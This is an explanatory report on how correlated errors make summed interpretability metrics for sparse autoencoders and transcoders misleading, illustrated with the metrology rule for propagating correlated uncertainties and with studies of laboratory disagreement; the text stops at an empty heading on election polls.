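# Correlated errors and the understatement of unexplained behavior in interpretability metrics

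## Unexplained behavior, and why its parts need not add up

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers divide a trained network into parts, propose an explanation of what the parts do, and check how much of the network's behavior the explanation reproduces. So far, explanations of large language models have always been incomplete. The unexplained behavior is whatever an explanation does not reproduce in the network's internal state or output.

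Researchers usually measure unexplained behavior in pieces, such as one error for each layer of the network or one effect for each part that the explanation omits. Whether adding the pieces gives the right total depends on how they vary together. The true total is larger than it would be for unrelated pieces if they tend to err in the same direction on the same inputs, and smaller if they tend to cancel. Measurement science has a standard rule for combining them that accounts for this and also weights each piece by how strongly it affects the result. No paper appears to apply this rule across interpretability metrics.

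### Activations and sparse explanations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Between input and output is a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. In the usual design, the transformer, a layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on one token at a time. Both blocks add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

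The obvious way to take a network apart is neuron by neuron. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, explain why many researchers gave that up: single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of feature at once, and attention heads and whole layers have similar problems. So researchers look for other components, and one popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rebuilds the first network's activations from a few active features at a time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic version in two lines:

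$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x+b_E),\qquad \hat{x}=W_D\,h+b_D$$

Here $x$ is the original activation vector. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $h$, and the ReLU function replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each nonzero entry of $h$. Training rewards a small squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and penalizes large or numerous entries in $h$. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can name.

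A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Their transcoder has 32,768 features at each layer, well over a million in all, and 360 of them are active on any one token.

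### Measuring what the explanation misses

Subtract the reconstruction from the original vector and what remains is the reconstruction error, itself a vector with one value for every token. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use "dark matter" for the variance in activations that SAEs leave unexplained. To turn a cloud of error vectors into one number, researchers commonly report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

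$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\bar{y}\rVert^2}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over tokens, $y$ is the vector that the SAE or transcoder should produce, $\hat{y}$ is what it does produce, and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of $y$. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the mean. Many papers report $1 - \text{FVU}$ as "explained variance".

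The definition varies slightly between papers. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses the average squared error as the numerator, as above, while *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error, summed over the vector's coordinates. The two numerators differ by the squared length of the average error. An SAE that is off by the same nonzero vector on every token would therefore get a perfect score under the second definition but not the first.

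FVU describes activations. It contains no information about whether an error matters to the model's predictions, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, point out about their own use of it. The usual remedy is to splice the reconstruction into the running model in place of the original activations and see what happens to the output. One can then compare the two sets of next-token probabilities with the KL divergence,

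$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p$ is the original model's distribution and $q$ is the altered one. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. If the original model gives two tokens even odds and the altered model gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is about 0.51.

One can also look at the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. "Loss recovered" converts this into a score. The recipe in *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) takes three runs over the same text: one with the original activations, one with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, and one with zeros in their place. The score is the share of the damage done by the zeros that the reconstruction avoids:

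$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

The score depends heavily on the loss with zeros. Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 3, and the loss with zeros is 12. The score is 90%, although the SAE raised the loss by half. If the loss with zeros were 7 instead, the same SAE would score 80%. The plain increase in loss, which McDougall and colleagues report, is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the loss with zeros.

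None of these metrics is enough to show whether an SAE is good. McDougall and colleagues write that the field has no consensus on a reliable metric, and Karvonen and colleagues treat accurate reconstruction with few active features as necessary but not sufficient. They note that an SAE with infinitely many features could in theory reconstruct everything with one active feature at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it. This section addresses the narrower problem of what happens to these metrics when someone combines several of them into a total.

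### The variance of a sum

Take a quantity $X$ that changes from token to token, say one coordinate of an error vector. Its variance is the average squared deviation from its mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of that. For two quantities, the covariance is the average product of their deviations:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mathbb{E}X)(Y-\mathbb{E}Y)\big]$$

The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is positive when they tend to be above their means together and below them together, and negative when one tends to be above its mean while the other is below. Covariance depends on the units, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between -1 and 1.

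Now add the two quantities. Write $a$ for the deviation of $X$ and $b$ for the deviation of $Y$. The deviation of the sum is $a+b$, and its square is $a^2+b^2+2ab$. Averaging over tokens gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(X+Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

With more than two quantities, the same expansion includes each variance once and a cross term for each pair, equal to twice their covariance. Random's *Covariance and Correlation*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, notes that the variance of a sum can be larger than, smaller than, or equal to the sum of the variances, depending on the covariances.

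Suppose an explanation has two errors that feed into the same quantity, each with a variance equal to 5% of that quantity's total variance, and that the errors have a correlation of 0.8. (These numbers are invented.) Their covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, or 0.8 × 5% = 4%. The cross term is twice that, or 8%, so the combined error variance is 5% + 5% + 8% = 18% of the total, while simple addition gives 10%. Adding the standard deviations in quadrature, which means taking the square root of the sum of their squares, makes the same mistake and gives a combined standard deviation about a quarter too low.

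Error vectors follow the same rule, with the dot product in place of ordinary multiplication. The squared length of $e_1+e_2$ is the sum of their squared lengths plus twice $e_1\cdot e_2$. The rule also explains why the FVU of a single layer is a sound measure of squared error. FVU sums the squared errors over the coordinates of one vector, and by Pythagoras this sum equals the vector's squared length, however correlated the coordinates are.

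MLP outputs add together in the residual stream, so if each transcoder reads the original model's activations, the error in their combined output is the sum of the layers' error vectors. The squared size of that sum includes the products of different layers' errors as well as each layer's own squared error. The overall FVU that Zhuo and colleagues report, about 27% for their cross-layer transcoder, is a plain average of 36 per-layer values. It is a reasonable summary of how well individual layers are reconstructed, but it leaves out the products between layers, so it doesn't measure the unexplained share of their combined output.

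### Many components, and the effect of sign

The cross terms become more important as the number of components grows, because pairs multiply faster than components do. Let there be $k$ components, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair have the same correlation $r$. There are $k$ variances and $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, each pair contributes $2r\sigma^2$, and so

$$\text{total variance}=k\sigma^2\,\big(1+(k-1)\,r\big)$$

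Simple addition gives $k\sigma^2$. The bracket is the factor by which that is wrong:

| Components | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| 36 | 2.75 | 8.0 | 29.0 |

A correlation of 0.05 is small enough to ignore with two components, but with 36, one for each layer of the model above, it nearly triples the total.

Survey statisticians have long used the same factor. When pollsters interview people in clusters, such as neighborhoods, each extra interview adds less new information because neighbors resemble each other. Lynn and Gabler (2005), in the journal *Survey Methodology*, restate Leslie Kish's formula for the resulting inflation of the variance as $1+(b-1)\rho$, where $b$ is the number of people per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation within a cluster. They warn that the formula holds only when clusters are the same size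 and people have equal chances of selection. Similarly, the version above holds only when the components have equal variances and all pairs have the same correlation. Otherwise, one has to use the full sum over pairs.

FVU is a share, so it also depends on the variance of the output being explained. That output is a sum over layers too, and if its parts are positively correlated, the denominator rises. For example, if 36 layers have equal output variances, an FVU of 27% each, and pairwise correlations of 0.05 between errors and 0.02 between outputs, the unexplained share of the combined output is 27% × 2.75 / 1.7, or about 44%. The share stays at 27% if the two correlations are equal, and falls to about 16% if only the outputs are correlated. Under these assumptions, an averaged FVU is too low only if the errors are more correlated than the outputs, so positively correlated errors alone do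 not prove that it is.

When the errors are negatively correlated, simple addition overstates the unexplained part. If the two 5% errors have a correlation of -0.8, the cross term is -8% and the total is 2%, while simple addition gives 10%, which is five times too high. At a correlation of -1, the errors cancel completely.

Drawing all the balls from an urn without putting them back shows how more than two components can cancel completely. Random shows that any two draws from an urn of $m$ balls have a correlation of $-1/(m-1)$. The correlation is negative because drawing a red ball once makes red less likely on another draw. If the urn holds four balls, two of them red, each draw, scored 1 for red and 0 otherwise, has a variance of 1/4, and the four variances add up to 1. But drawing all four balls always gives two red ones, so the variance of the total is zero.

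The urn example also illustrates a limit on negative correlation. Because a variance can't be negative, $k$ components of equal variance can't share a correlation below $-1/(k-1)$, which is about -0.03 for 36 components. A shared positive correlation can go as high as 1, where the total is $k$ times the simple sum.

### Parts that do add

Some ways of dividing a quantity guarantee a cross term of zero. The most useful is the least-squares fit. Choose the linear function of $X$ that comes closest to $Y$ on average, in squared distance, and call what is left over the residual. If the residual still had some covariance with $X$, then adding a small multiple of $X$ to the fit, with the right sign, would shrink the residual further, and the fit would not have been the closest one. So at the best fit the covariance is zero. The same goes for every linear function of $X$, the fit itself included,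 and therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}(\text{fit})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{residual})$$

Geometrically, the fit is a projection of $Y$ and the residual is perpendicular to it, so their squared lengths add, again by the Pythagorean theorem. Engels and colleagues use this kind of regression to divide the SAE's error in two. The additivity is exact on the data used for the fit but only approximate on new data. For variances to add, the parts need only be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence. *Random* gives the example of a number spread evenly between -1 and 1 and its square. The number completely determines its square, but the two are uncorrelated, so their variances add.

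An SAE's reconstruction is generally not a least-squares projection, because training also has to keep the number of active features small. Zhuo and colleagues note that the penalty used in early SAEs shrinks the features it keeps. Imagine an SAE whose only fault is shrinkage, so that it returns exactly 0.8 of every activation vector, measured from the mean. The reconstruction has 64% of the original variance and the error has 4%. The remaining 32% is the cross term, which is positive because the reconstruction and the error point in the same direction. The explained share is 64% if it is measured by the reconstruction's variance, and 96% if it is measured as one minus the FVU. Both are correct measures of different quantities, and they differ only because the reconstruction and the error are correlated.

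For small errors, KL divergence approximately follows the same identity, even though it is not a variance. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. If an error shifts the logits slightly, a standard expansion shows that the KL divergence is about half the variance of the shift, taken over possible next tokens and weighted by the original model's probabilities. The KL divergence from two small shifts together is therefore about the sum of their separate KL divergences plus the covariance of the shifts. For example, two identical shifts with a KL divergence of 0.01 each produce about 0.04 together, not 0.02. For large errors the approximation fails, and the only way to know the combined effect is a joint measurement, in which all the errors are introduced at once and the output is examined.

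The cases that follow involve three accounting mistakes. The first is to add the sizes of several errors and drop the cross terms between them. The second is to add overlapping shares explained by several components, so that two components that each account for 60% of a behavior seem to account for 120%. The third is to compute shares from absolute values, which discard signs. Effects of +3 and -2 then count as 5 units of influence, though together they move the output by 1.

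## Ten resistors and one standard: the rule for correlated uncertainties

Physicists and engineers had to decide how to combine errors long before SAEs existed. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority on measurement, recognized that countries did not agree on how to express uncertainty. A questionnaire went to 32 national laboratories. Of the 21 that replied, almost all wanted one accepted way to combine uncertainties into a total, but they disagreed about which one. The work that followed led to the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM. Its core text, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), is the 1995 edition with minor corrections. The publisher is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), whose eight member organizations include ISO and the international unions for physics and chemistry.

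The GUM has since grown into a series. Its introduction, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), counts essentially computational processes as measurements, so its scope does not exclude neural networks. A part devoted to examples, ISO's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2026), came out in July 2026. The working group behind the series has also taken an interest in AI. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) describe a November 2025 workshop whose main conclusions concern terminology, the quality of AI data and results, and classification tasks, and do not mention interpretability.

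### The law of propagation of uncertainty

A laboratory usually starts from an uncertainty budget, a table that lists the sources of uncertainty in a measured value and the size of each. Each entry is a standard uncertainty, an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. The entries may be in different units, such as volts and degrees, so the laboratory has to convert each one into its effect on the result before combining them.

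Let the result be $y=f(x_1,\dots,x_N)$, where the $x_i$ are the input values and $f$ is the formula that turns them into the result. The law of propagation of uncertainty, as JCGM gives it, is

$$u_c^2(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i^2\,u^2(x_i)+2\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N}c_i\,c_j\,u(x_i)\,u(x_j)\,r(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $u(x_i)$ is the standard uncertainty of input $i$, $r(x_i,x_j)$ is the correlation between two inputs, and $u_c(y)$ is the combined standard uncertainty of the result. The sensitivity coefficient $c_i$ is the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the result changes with $x_i$ while the other inputs stay fixed. A laboratory that doesn't know the formula can measure $c_i$ by changing input $i$ slightly and observing how the result changes.

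The law of propagation of uncertainty is again the variance of a sum, with each input's error weighted by its sensitivity coefficient. Summing in quadrature keeps only the squared terms and omits the cross terms. A cross term has the sign of the product of the two coefficients and the correlation, so a positive correlation reduces the total variance when the coefficients have opposite signs.

A physicist never sees the individual errors and has to reason about their likely spread. An interpretability researcher has both the original activations and the reconstruction, and so can compute the error on every token and the covariances between errors. JCGM shows that the same formula applies to uncertain values and to errors, provided that the errors average zero. If an SAE's errors have nonzero averages, those averages add up with their signs, weighted by the sensitivity coefficients, and the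 square of that sum is added to the variance.

### The ten resistors

JCGM uses ten 1,000-ohm resistors to show the error that results from omitting the cross terms. A laboratory calibrates each resistor by comparing it with the same 1,000-ohm standard. The standard's certified value has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and the comparisons add practically no further uncertainty. The laboratory then joins the ten resistors in series to make a 10,000-ohm reference and needs to know the uncertainty of its resistance.

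The total is the sum of the ten resistances, so every sensitivity coefficient is 1. Each resistance has the standard's uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and each pair has a correlation of 1. The ten variances add up to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The 45 pairs each contribute 2 × 0.01, adding 0.9. The combined variance is therefore 1.0, and the standard uncertainty is 1 ohm. Summing in quadrature leaves out the pair terms and gives 0.32 ohm.

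The answer also follows without the formula. If the standard is 0.1 ohm above its certified value, so is every resistor calibrated against it, and the chain is 1 ohm too high. The errors can't cancel because all ten resistors have the same error. OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020), a later part of the GUM on building measurement models, works through the same example and calls the quadrature result "too small by a factor of 3".

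The correlation is lower if the comparisons are less precise. Suppose that each comparison has an independent standard uncertainty of 100 parts per million, as large as that of the standard itself. The correlation between any two resistors is then 0.5, according to JCGM. At 10 parts per million it is 0.990. Each resistor now has a variance of 0.02, half of it shared, so the ten variances sum to 0.2 and the cross terms still add 0.9. Even with the correlation roughly halved, the total uncertainty is 1.05 ohms, whereas quadrature would give 0.45 ohm. As the chain gets longer, the shared part of the uncertainty grows in proportion to the number of resistors, while the independent part grows only with the square root of that number.

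If we subtract one resistor's value from another's, the coefficients are +1 and -1, so the shared error cancels and the uncertainty inherited from the standard is zero. Quadrature gives 0.14 ohm. With the same two calibrations and the same correlation, quadrature therefore understates the uncertainty of a sum and overstates the uncertainty of a difference.

### Resistance, reactance and impedance

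The resistor example has equal uncertainties and perfect correlation. Another of JCGM's examples, numbered H.2, is less tidy. A technician applies an alternating voltage to a circuit element and reads three things at once: the voltage amplitude $V$, the current amplitude $I$ and the phase angle $\phi$ between them. From these come the resistance $R$, the reactance $X$ (the part of the opposition to current that stores energy rather than dissipating it) and the impedance $Z$, which combines the two:

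$$R=\frac{V}{I}\cos\phi,\qquad X=\frac{V}{I}\sin\phi,\qquad Z=\frac{V}{I}$$

Five sets of simultaneous readings give average values of 4.9990 volts, 19.6610 milliamperes and 1.04446 radians, with standard uncertainties of 0.0032, 0.0095 and 0.00075 in the same units. The readings are correlated, with coefficients of -0.36 between voltage and current, 0.86 between voltage and phase, and -0.65 between current and phase. The results are 127.732 ohms for $R$, 219.847 ohms for $X$ and 254.260 ohms for $Z$.

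The first three rows of the table below give each input's standard uncertainty times its sensitivity coefficient, calculated here from the rounded values above. The last two rows come from JCGM.

| In ohms | R | X | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of voltage | +0.082 | +0.141 | +0.163 |
| Effect of current | -0.062 | -0.106 | -0.123 |
| Effect of phase | -0.165 | +0.096 | 0 |
| Combined uncertainty, covariances dropped | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.204 |
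| Combined uncertainty, covariances included | 0.071 | 0.295 | 0.236 |

The resistance, reactance and impedance are all calculated from the same fifteen readings. Dropping the covariances makes the uncertainty of the resistance 2.7 times too large, that of the reactance about a third too small, and that of the impedance about 14% too small.

The signs in the first three rows explain the difference. Voltage and phase tended to be high together. A high voltage raises the calculated resistance and a high phase lowers it, so the two errors largely cancel. The three variance terms for $R$ sum to 0.0377, the cross terms sum to -0.0328, and only 0.0049 remains. A high phase raises the calculated reactance, as a high voltage does. All three cross terms for the reactance are positive, and they more than double its variance.

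One can also get the right answer without calculating any covariance. Because the technician took the readings in sets, one can compute a resistance from each set and then take the standard uncertainty of the average. The five resistances are 127.67, 127.89, 127.51, 127.71 and 127.88 ohms, and the standard uncertainty of their average is 0.071 ohm, the same as before. JCGM prefers this method here because it follows how the data were collected and avoids an approximation. The method is analogous to a joint measurement on a neural network.

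GTC's *Resistance and reactance measurement (GUM H2)*, a page of documentation for a software library, repeats the calculation and gets an uncertainty of 0.070 ohm for the resistance. It attributes the small discrepancies to rounding in the GUM. A larger problem is that the example has only five readings. According to JCGM's own table, a standard uncertainty estimated from five readings is itself uncertain by about 36%. The correlations are even less certain. The usual approximate 95% interval for the correlation of -0.36 between voltage and current runs from about -0.94 to 0.77. The example shows how the rule works, but the second digit of such a correlation is unreliable. The GTC page also notes that the standard formula for widening an interval when readings are few is invalid for correlated inputs.

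The row without the covariances would be correct for a different experiment. If the technician had taken five voltage readings, then five current readings, then five phase readings, there would be no reason to pair the first voltage with the first current, and JCGM would set the correlations to zero. It also calls this poor procedure, because the voltage across a fixed impedance and the current through it are directly related. Similarly, researchers who measure SAE errors at different layers on different samples of text can report each layer's variance, but they lack the pairing needed to compute the cross terms.

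### Where the covariances come from

For simultaneous readings, the covariance comes straight from the data. If $q_k$ and $r_k$ are the $k$-th readings of two quantities, and $\bar q$ and $\bar r$ are the averages of $n$ such pairs, the estimated covariance of the two averages is

$$s(\bar q,\bar r)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(q_k-\bar q)(r_k-\bar r)$$

The denominator has an extra $n$ because averages of many readings vary less than single readings. The formula for the covariance of two errors on a single token, rather than of their averages over a data set, does not include it.

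Repeated readings can't reveal everything. Measure the ten resistors against the same standard a thousand times and the readings will show no trace of the standard's error, since it is the same every time. For such cases one traces both inputs back to the things they depend on. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both depend on independent quantities $q_1,\dots,q_L$, the covariance is

$$u(x_1,x_2)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial q_l}\,\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial q_l}\,u^2(q_l)$$

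A quantity that affects only one of the two has a derivative of zero for the other, so only shared sources contribute.

The editors van der Veen, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *Good practice in evaluating measurement uncertainty*, include a chapter on correlated quantities with a budget that shows how this works. A laboratory uses the average of two platinum thermometers to calibrate a third one. The entries are in thousandths of a kelvin:

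| Source | Thermometer 1 | Thermometer 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference used to calibrate both | 2.50 | 2.50 | yes |
| Uneven temperature of the bath | 0.98 | 0.98 | yes |
| Drift | 0.06 | 0.06 | no |
| Repeatability | 0.13 | 0.04 | no |
| Adjustment from calibration curve | 0.39 | 0.60 | no |
| Stability | 1.62 | 1.62 | no |
| Combined | 3.16 | 3.19 | |

Within each column the sources are unrelated, so quadrature gives the correct combined value. The first two rows are the same errors in both columns, so the covariance between the columns is the sum of their squares, 7.21, and the correlation is about 0.7. The average has sensitivity coefficients of one half, so its uncertainty is 2.94 with the covariance and 2.25 without it. The mistake of omitting the covariance appears only when someone combines the two columns. A table of reconstruction errors by layer carries the same risk,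 and it doesn't show which errors are shared.

It is often simplest to treat the shared source as a separate input. Each resistor is then $R_i=\alpha_iR_S$, where $R_S$ is the standard and $\alpha_i$ is the ratio found in the comparison, and the resistance of the chain is $R_S$ times the sum of the ratios. These inputs are independent, so the simple law without cross terms applies. The sensitivity coefficient of $R_S$ is the sum of the ratios, about 10, so the standard's uncertainty of 0.1 ohm contributes 1 ohm to the uncertainty of the chain.

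The same method works when ignoring a correlation overstates the uncertainty. Laboratories often compare their result with the average of a group they belong to. Take three laboratories, each with an independent standard uncertainty of one unit. Their average has a variance of 1/3. If the first laboratory treats its own result and the average as independent, it gets a variance of 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 for the difference. But its result is part of the average, so in terms of the original values the difference is $(2x_1-x_2-x_3)/3$, with a variance of (4 + 1 + 1)/9 = 2/3. Van der Veen and colleagues say independence is "completely wrongly" assumed in this case, since the assumption doubles the variance.

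Rewriting requires information about the shared source, which OIML notes is often missing when one laboratory calibrates a standard and another uses it. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest asking the first laboratory for the covariance or, failing that, estimating the correlation by reasoning. If two weights were calibrated against the same standard, for example, the correlation is at least known to be positive. Its size depends partly on when the laboratory weighed them. Errors from air buoyancy are nearly independent if it weighed the two in different weather, and almost fully shared if it weighed them on the same day.

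### When inputs count as independent

JCGM lets a laboratory set a covariance to zero if the inputs are uncorrelated (for example, because they come from separate experiments), if one of them is effectively constant, or if there is "insufficient information to evaluate the covariance". JCGM also warns that separate experiments may not be independent if they use the same instrument.

The last condition is hard to defend as a general licence. Not knowing a correlation is no reason to think it is zero, and on this reading a laboratory that had lost the calibration records in the resistor example would be entitled to report 0.32 ohm. The rest of the guidance is stricter. The same document requires laboratories to account for correlations that are present and significant. Van der Veen and colleagues observe that leaving out a covariance amounts to setting it to zero, which "should be justified",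 and JCGM's 2023 introduction warns that omitting dependencies without justification can lead to wrong decisions. A laboratory that can't estimate a correlation can still calculate limits on the total, a method this report takes up later for interpretability.

Assuming independence by default can understate uncertainty, as an example with pH shows. Certificates for reference solutions list pH values at certain temperatures, and users interpolate between them. The listed values share most of their error, which comes from a convention used to define the pH scale. In a typical case, interpolation with full correlation gives a standard uncertainty of 0.0051, which matches the certificate. Assuming independence gives 0.0041, so the interpolated value appears more certain than the values it came from. Van der Veen and colleagues point out that one could then interpolate from the new values back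 to the original temperatures, get a smaller uncertainty again, and repeat this indefinitely.

### Where the linear rule fails

The law is exact when the result is a weighted sum of the inputs, as with resistors in series or layer errors added in the residual stream. For other formulas it uses a straight-line approximation around the measured values, which is accurate only if the formula is nearly linear over the range of the errors.

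The law fails completely where the slope is zero. Suppose a technician measures the height of a column of liquid with a ruler that may lean slightly. A lean in either direction makes the reading too long. When the ruler is vertical, the sensitivity coefficient for the angle is zero, so the law includes no uncertainty from the lean. JCGM derives the right treatment from the next term of the expansion. With its formulas, a standard uncertainty of 0.01 radian in the angle, within one plane, makes a one-meter reading 0.05 mm too long on average and adds an uncertainty of 0.07 mm.

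KL divergence also has its minimum at zero error, so applying the linear law to it directly would give no effect. The approximation in the previous section therefore started from the shifts in the logits.

In milder cases one can add higher-order terms. In JCGM's example of a 50 mm end gauge, a metal length standard, they raise the uncertainty from 32 to 34 nanometers. The JCGM minutes of January 2026 describe a significant inconsistency in how the 2008 text treats these higher-order terms, and an amendment was by then in its final circulation. The inconsistency does not concern the covariance terms used here.

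OIML suggests checking whether the straight line is good enough by raising and lowering each input in turn by one standard uncertainty and comparing the actual result with the linear prediction. The Monte Carlo method, which JCGM treats as the gold standard, is a more rigorous check. A computer draws many sets of inputs at random from their joint distribution, calculates the result for each, and measures the spread. This method handles curvature, but the joint distribution must still include the correlations.

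The quick check moves one input at a time, so it can miss cases where the linear rule fails. Suppose the result is the product of two inputs, both estimated at zero. Moving either input alone leaves the product at zero, as the linear rule predicts, so the check passes. The product changes only when both inputs move at once.

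## Error bars that proved too small in laboratories, polls and AI evaluations

A laboratory that applies the law of propagation of uncertainty correctly should state an uncertainty that matches its real errors. Usually this can't be checked, because nobody knows the true value. But sometimes several laboratories measure the same quantity and disagree by more than their stated uncertainties can explain, and sometimes the true value becomes known later, as it does after an election. Large collections of both kinds of record exist, and in both the error bars were too small. Omitted correlations explain only some of this.

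### Disagreements between laboratories

Bailey (2018), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medical research, nuclear physics, particle physics and interlaboratory comparisons, in which many laboratories measure the same sample or standard without seeing each other's results. Each quantity had to have at least five independent measurements with clearly stated uncertainties.

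For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference between the two values by their combined uncertainty:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{|x_i-x_j|}{\sqrt{u_i^2+u_j^2}}$$

If one laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another reports 110 ± 4, the difference is 10 and the combined uncertainty is 5, so $z$ is 2. This method compares repeated measurements with each other, so it can be used without knowing the true value. A quantity with ten measurements yields 45 pairs, so each pair gets a weight of 10/45 to keep heavily studied quantities from dominating.

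If the stated uncertainties are right and errors follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, $z$ should exceed 5 in about 6 pairs out of 10 million. The actual rates were far higher:

| Share of pairs with z above | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 58% | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Key comparisons only | 46% | 23% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
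| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Normal distribution | 32% | 4.6% | 0.00006% | about 0 |

The second row covers a subset of the data in the first. In key comparisons, national laboratories test their most important measurement standards against each other, so these results should be about as good as measurements can be. But about one pair of results in sixteen differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty.

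Some of the causes were later found. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value of Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties away from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the problem to a wrong assumption about one piece of equipment. Several half-lives measured by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) disagreed with other results because a ring that positioned the samples had been slowly slipping for 35 years. Nobody had included these errors in the uncertainty budget at all, so they are different from missing cross terms.

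### What disagreement can reveal about correlation

Correlation affects $z$ in opposite ways depending on where it occurs. If a laboratory leaves out a positive covariance between two entries in its own uncertainty budget, and both entries push the result in the same direction, its stated uncertainty $u_i$ is too small. Its $z$ is then too large, and the laboratory seems to disagree with others more than it should.

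Now suppose that two laboratories share an error, perhaps because they use the same method. The shared error cancels in the difference, as it did between two resistors. Bailey gives the denominator that would then be correct:

$$\sqrt{u_i^2+u_j^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j)}$$

When the covariance is positive, this denominator is smaller than the one in the original formula. Ignoring the covariance therefore makes $z$ too small, and the laboratories appear to agree better than they actually do.

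Understating uncertainties and ignoring correlations between errors are mistakes that can hide each other. If two laboratories each state an uncertainty of 1 when the real figure is 2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the variance of the difference between their results is 4 + 4 - 6 = 2. The stated uncertainties give the same variance, 1 + 1 = 2, when the errors are treated as independent. Comparing their results would not reveal a problem, although both error bars are half the size they should be.

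Bailey couldn't estimate the covariance for individual pairs, but could put a bound on its effect. Negative correlation between laboratories can inflate $z$ by a factor of at most 1.41, far too little to explain the table. Positive correlation is much more likely, and would mean the real disagreement is worse. There is some evidence of it in physics, where two results are more likely to agree if they were published close together in time. This suggests that physicists share methods or are influenced by what they expect to find. The medical data show no such pattern. Interlaboratory comparisons avoid the influence of expectations, but the participants still share procedures and types of instrument, so Bailey expects truly independent measurements to disagree even more.

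In the ten-resistor example, quadrature made the uncertainty too small by a factor of 3.2. If every laboratory understated its uncertainty by that factor, and the errors were otherwise normal and independent between laboratories, about 11% of pairs would have a $z$ above 5. This is close to the real 12%, so that figure can't be read as the share of laboratories that forget their cross terms. A uniform understatement doesn't fit the rest of the data, however. It would give 75% of pairs a $z$ above 1, against 58% in the data, and only 0.16% a $z$ above 10, against 4.2%. The real results include both more close agreements and more very large disagreements than it would produce.

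If all error bars were too small by the same factor, the bell curve would be wider but keep its shape. The distributions in Bailey's data instead have heavy tails. The probability of a large disagreement falls roughly as a power of its size, far more slowly than in a bell curve. Such tails can arise if each measurement has its own true spread and these spreads vary enormously. In Bailey's model, researchers look for hidden errors by repeating a measurement under different conditions. They find most of the large errors but miss some, because they can make only a few independent checks.

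Omitted covariances of very different sizes could contribute to that variation, but so could slipping rings and typing errors. Heavy tails alone therefore don't prove that anyone omitted a covariance. Bailey had only the final uncertainties, not the budgets behind them, so the data can't show how much omitted covariances contributed.

When six leading national laboratories measured physical standards such as mass and length, their results had far lighter tails than the other results, though still heavier than a bell curve's. The same laboratories did no better than others at analytical chemistry, such as measuring the mercury in salmon. Bailey credits shared methods and regular comparisons for the good results. But laboratories that share a method also share its errors, and Bailey warns that consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy.

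### Election polls and the error they share

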